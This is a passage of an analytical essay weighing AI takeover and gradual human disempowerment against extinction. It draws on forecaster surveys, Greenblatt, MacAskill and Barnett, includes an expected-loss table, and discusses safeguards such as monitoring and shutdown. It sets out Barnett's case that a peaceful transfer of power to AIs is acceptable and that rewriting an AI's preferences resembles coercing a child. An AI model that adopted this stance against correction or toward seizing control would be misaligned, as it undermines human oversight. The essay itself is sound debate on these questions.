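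The typical worried forecaster thought AI would probably be in charge by 2045, yet put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only about 15%. That leaves at least 35% for futures in which AI is in charge and people are alive, more than twice the figure for extinction. But some of these futures may not involve disempowerment, since AIs could have most of the power and still do what people want. Several participants said they wouldn't necessarily regard AI taking charge as bad.

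One worried participant instead thought existential catastrophe was more likely than an AI takeover that people survive. After giving more thought to such takeovers, this person put them at 10% and cut their estimate of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55%. The study counted only extinction or a near-total collapse lasting a million years as an existential catastrophe, so a comfortable life under AI rule didn't qualify.

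These forecasts are the best direct evidence on which outcome is more likely, but they come from only 22 people in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Individual judgements since then mostly agree with them. Greenblatt gives a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover, which makes survival three times as likely as extinction. The philosopher William MacAskill gives humanity perhaps an 80% or higher chance of surviving beyond 2100 if AIs disempower it, although a reader told him there were compelling arguments that extinction was the most likely result. Humans could also lose control through slow displacement without a takeover, which adds to the chance of that outcome. The evidence suggests that loss of control is more likely than extinction, but no one has measured by how much.

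### How bad each outcome is, and for whom

For people alive today, dying would be much worse than losing influence but living comfortably. A nurse in Manila has almost no say in where civilisation is going, so she might hardly notice if AIs took over the big decisions. If she died, she would lose decades with her family. But her comfort under AI rule would depend on rulers she couldn't remove. Greenblatt also mentions outcomes for living people that are as bad as death or worse.

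The gap in badness narrows for someone who cares mainly about the long-run future, which could contain vastly more people than are alive now. Greenblatt, in his Redwood Research notes, expects that humanity's disempowerment would probably make the future much less good even if everyone survived, because AIs would decide how to use the resources of space. MacAskill argues that AIs would spread to the stars in essentially every case where they disempower humanity. If so, the stakes lie in who guides that future, and the survival of a few billion people on one planet adds little to its total value.

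How the two outcomes compare in badness depends on how value grows with resources. Suppose AIs leave humanity a thousandth of the reachable universe. If a future with ten times the resources is worth ten times as much, people have lost 99.9% of what they could have had. But a thousandth of the reachable universe still contains an enormous number of stars. Someone who thinks a few thousand flourishing worlds would achieve most of what matters could consider this a good result and would think extinction far worse.

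Survival could also be worse than extinction. Greenblatt thinks training might leave an AI with some distorted preference about humans, which could lead it to fill part of the universe with things that are bad on balance, though probably much less bad than deliberate torture. Anyone who gives great weight to suffering might prefer an empty universe.

### Barnett's defence of a peaceful transfer

Matthew Barnett questions whether losing control would be a disaster. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which humanity's share of wealth, status and decisions shrinks while people keep their rights and property. His definition of "peaceful" excludes AIs that steal from people, subvert the law so that people lose all their rights, or heat the atmosphere until nobody can live in it.

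Barnett then argues that what matters about a mind is what it can think and want, not whether it runs on neurons or silicon. We let children grow up and gain adult freedoms and power, so he sees no reason to deny the same to an AI with comparable abilities. To test the usual view of alignment, he imagines parents who genetically engineer a child to serve them and forcibly rewrite the child's preferences if it develops its own, even a harmless wish to collect paperclips. Most people would find this horrifying, and Barnett thinks they should be troubled by similar plans for AIs.

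In another thought experiment, engineers build robots that behave exactly like people and feel happiness and pain as people do. The robots work, save and lawfully acquire most of the world's wealth. Humans lose their dominance, but Barnett sees no more reason to object than if another group of humans had become rich. He says anyone who fears a peaceful transfer of dominance to real AIs should identify a moral difference between those AIs and the robots.

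AIs might have no experiences and could fill the galaxy with activity that nobody enjoys. Or they might have experiences but want things that are worthless or cruel. Barnett doubts both. Consciousness seems widespread among animals, so he thinks it probably does something useful and could arise in machines that do similar things. He expects advanced AIs to have rich and varied goals, not an obsession with paperclips or the digits of pi. He is also inclined to think that an entity's moral worth depends on whether it has meaningful preferences, even if it can't feel pleasure or pain as we do.

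The robot example works as an argument against prejudice. But it assumes that the robots feel what people feel, so it can't show that the AIs that companies build will be like them. If there were a 50% chance that AIs had no experiences, handing them the future would risk half of its expected value on a question nobody knows how to settle.

A critic of Barnett accepted that some AIs could have a right to become powerful, but stressed their creators' responsibility. If an oracle told us that the babies in a nursery would run the world, we would take unusual care over their upbringing. The critic also feared that AIs in lawful control might decide that humans were using too many resources, gradually reduce humans' rights, and leave a small population in something like a nature reserve. Barnett agreed that people should try to shape the future well. His argument defends relative disempowerment,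 and the nature reserve would violate his conditions, but people who had given up control could not enforce them.

### Whether anyone could undo it

Extinction is permanent, whereas people who have lost influence might regain it. A slow displacement is therefore less serious in its early years, while people can still reverse it. After a complete takeover, the chance of recovery might be close to zero, because the AIs would have the power and a reason to prevent it.

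MacAskill thinks that if a biological disaster killed everyone, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while the Earth was still habitable. An extinction that left no AIs running could therefore leave more possibilities open in the distant future than permanent rule by AIs with worthless goals, which matters to anyone who judges outcomes only by the long run.

### Changing the weights

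Suppose there is a 2% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of comfortable disempowerment, and let 100 stand for a total loss. Extinction is a loss of 100 for people now alive and 100 for the long-run future. Disempowerment is a loss of only 10 for people now alive, but 95 for the long-run future rather than 100, because humanity has a 5% chance of recovering fully. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives the expected loss from each risk.

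| What counts | Extinction | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Only the long-run future | 2.0 | 9.5 |
| Both equally | 2.0 | 5.25 |
| Both equally, if a future run by AIs is 95% as good as one run by humans | 1.05 | 0.75 |

Extinction is the greater worry for someone who counts only people now alive, but disempowerment becomes the greater worry once the long-run future gets about 12% of the weight. In the last row, AIs outlive humanity and put the universe to good use, so the long-run future loses only 5 in either case. Extinction is then the greater worry again because it still kills everyone now alive.

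In all four rows, extinction is the worse outcome if it happens. Disempowerment has the greater expected harm in two of them only because it is five times as likely. Someone could therefore agree that dying is worse than losing control and still have good reason to put more effort into preventing loss of control.

### Whether the distinction should change what people do

Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements about deaths after a takeover are "very action-guiding". On typical views, he says, it shouldn't matter much whether someone expects 25% or 90% of people to die, or puts the chance of extinction at 10% or 90%. Preventing the takeover would also prevent the deaths, and the survivors of a takeover would still have lost control of the future.

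This is convincing to people who care mostly about the long run, but less so to those who care mostly about people now alive. Suppose that building a powerful AI today carries a 10% chance of takeover, and that waiting would remove the risk. Suppose also, very generously, that a safe AI would prevent every death from then on. If a takeover kills 25% of people on average, building the AI now would kill 200 million people in expectation, about as many as die worldwide in three years and four months. Someone who counted only these lives would therefore accept a delay of up to that long. If a takeover kills 90%, the expected deaths rise to 720 million and the acceptable delay to about 12 years.

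Greenblatt's point also applies only to disasters that begin with a takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that different routes to catastrophe need different safeguards, and that blocking one route may leave the others open. Developers can guard against a sudden seizure by testing AIs before release, limiting their access, monitoring them and keeping the means to shut them down. These measures would not have helped the agriculture ministry, which had an obedient AI but had lost its own experts. Vaccines, food stores and remote shelters might keep the species alive through an engineered plague, but they would not keep elections meaningful.

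Some safeguards against one outcome make the other more likely. AIs that controlled laboratories and hospitals might stop a plague faster than officials could, but people would then depend on them for survival. People could also save billions of lives by negotiating a surrender to AIs that gave up control permanently. In such cases, people have to decide how much worse dying would be than losing control.

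The two dangers also differ in how much warning they give. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to prompt new protections before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If AIs displace people slowly, there may be no such disaster, and a government that waited for one might act too late.
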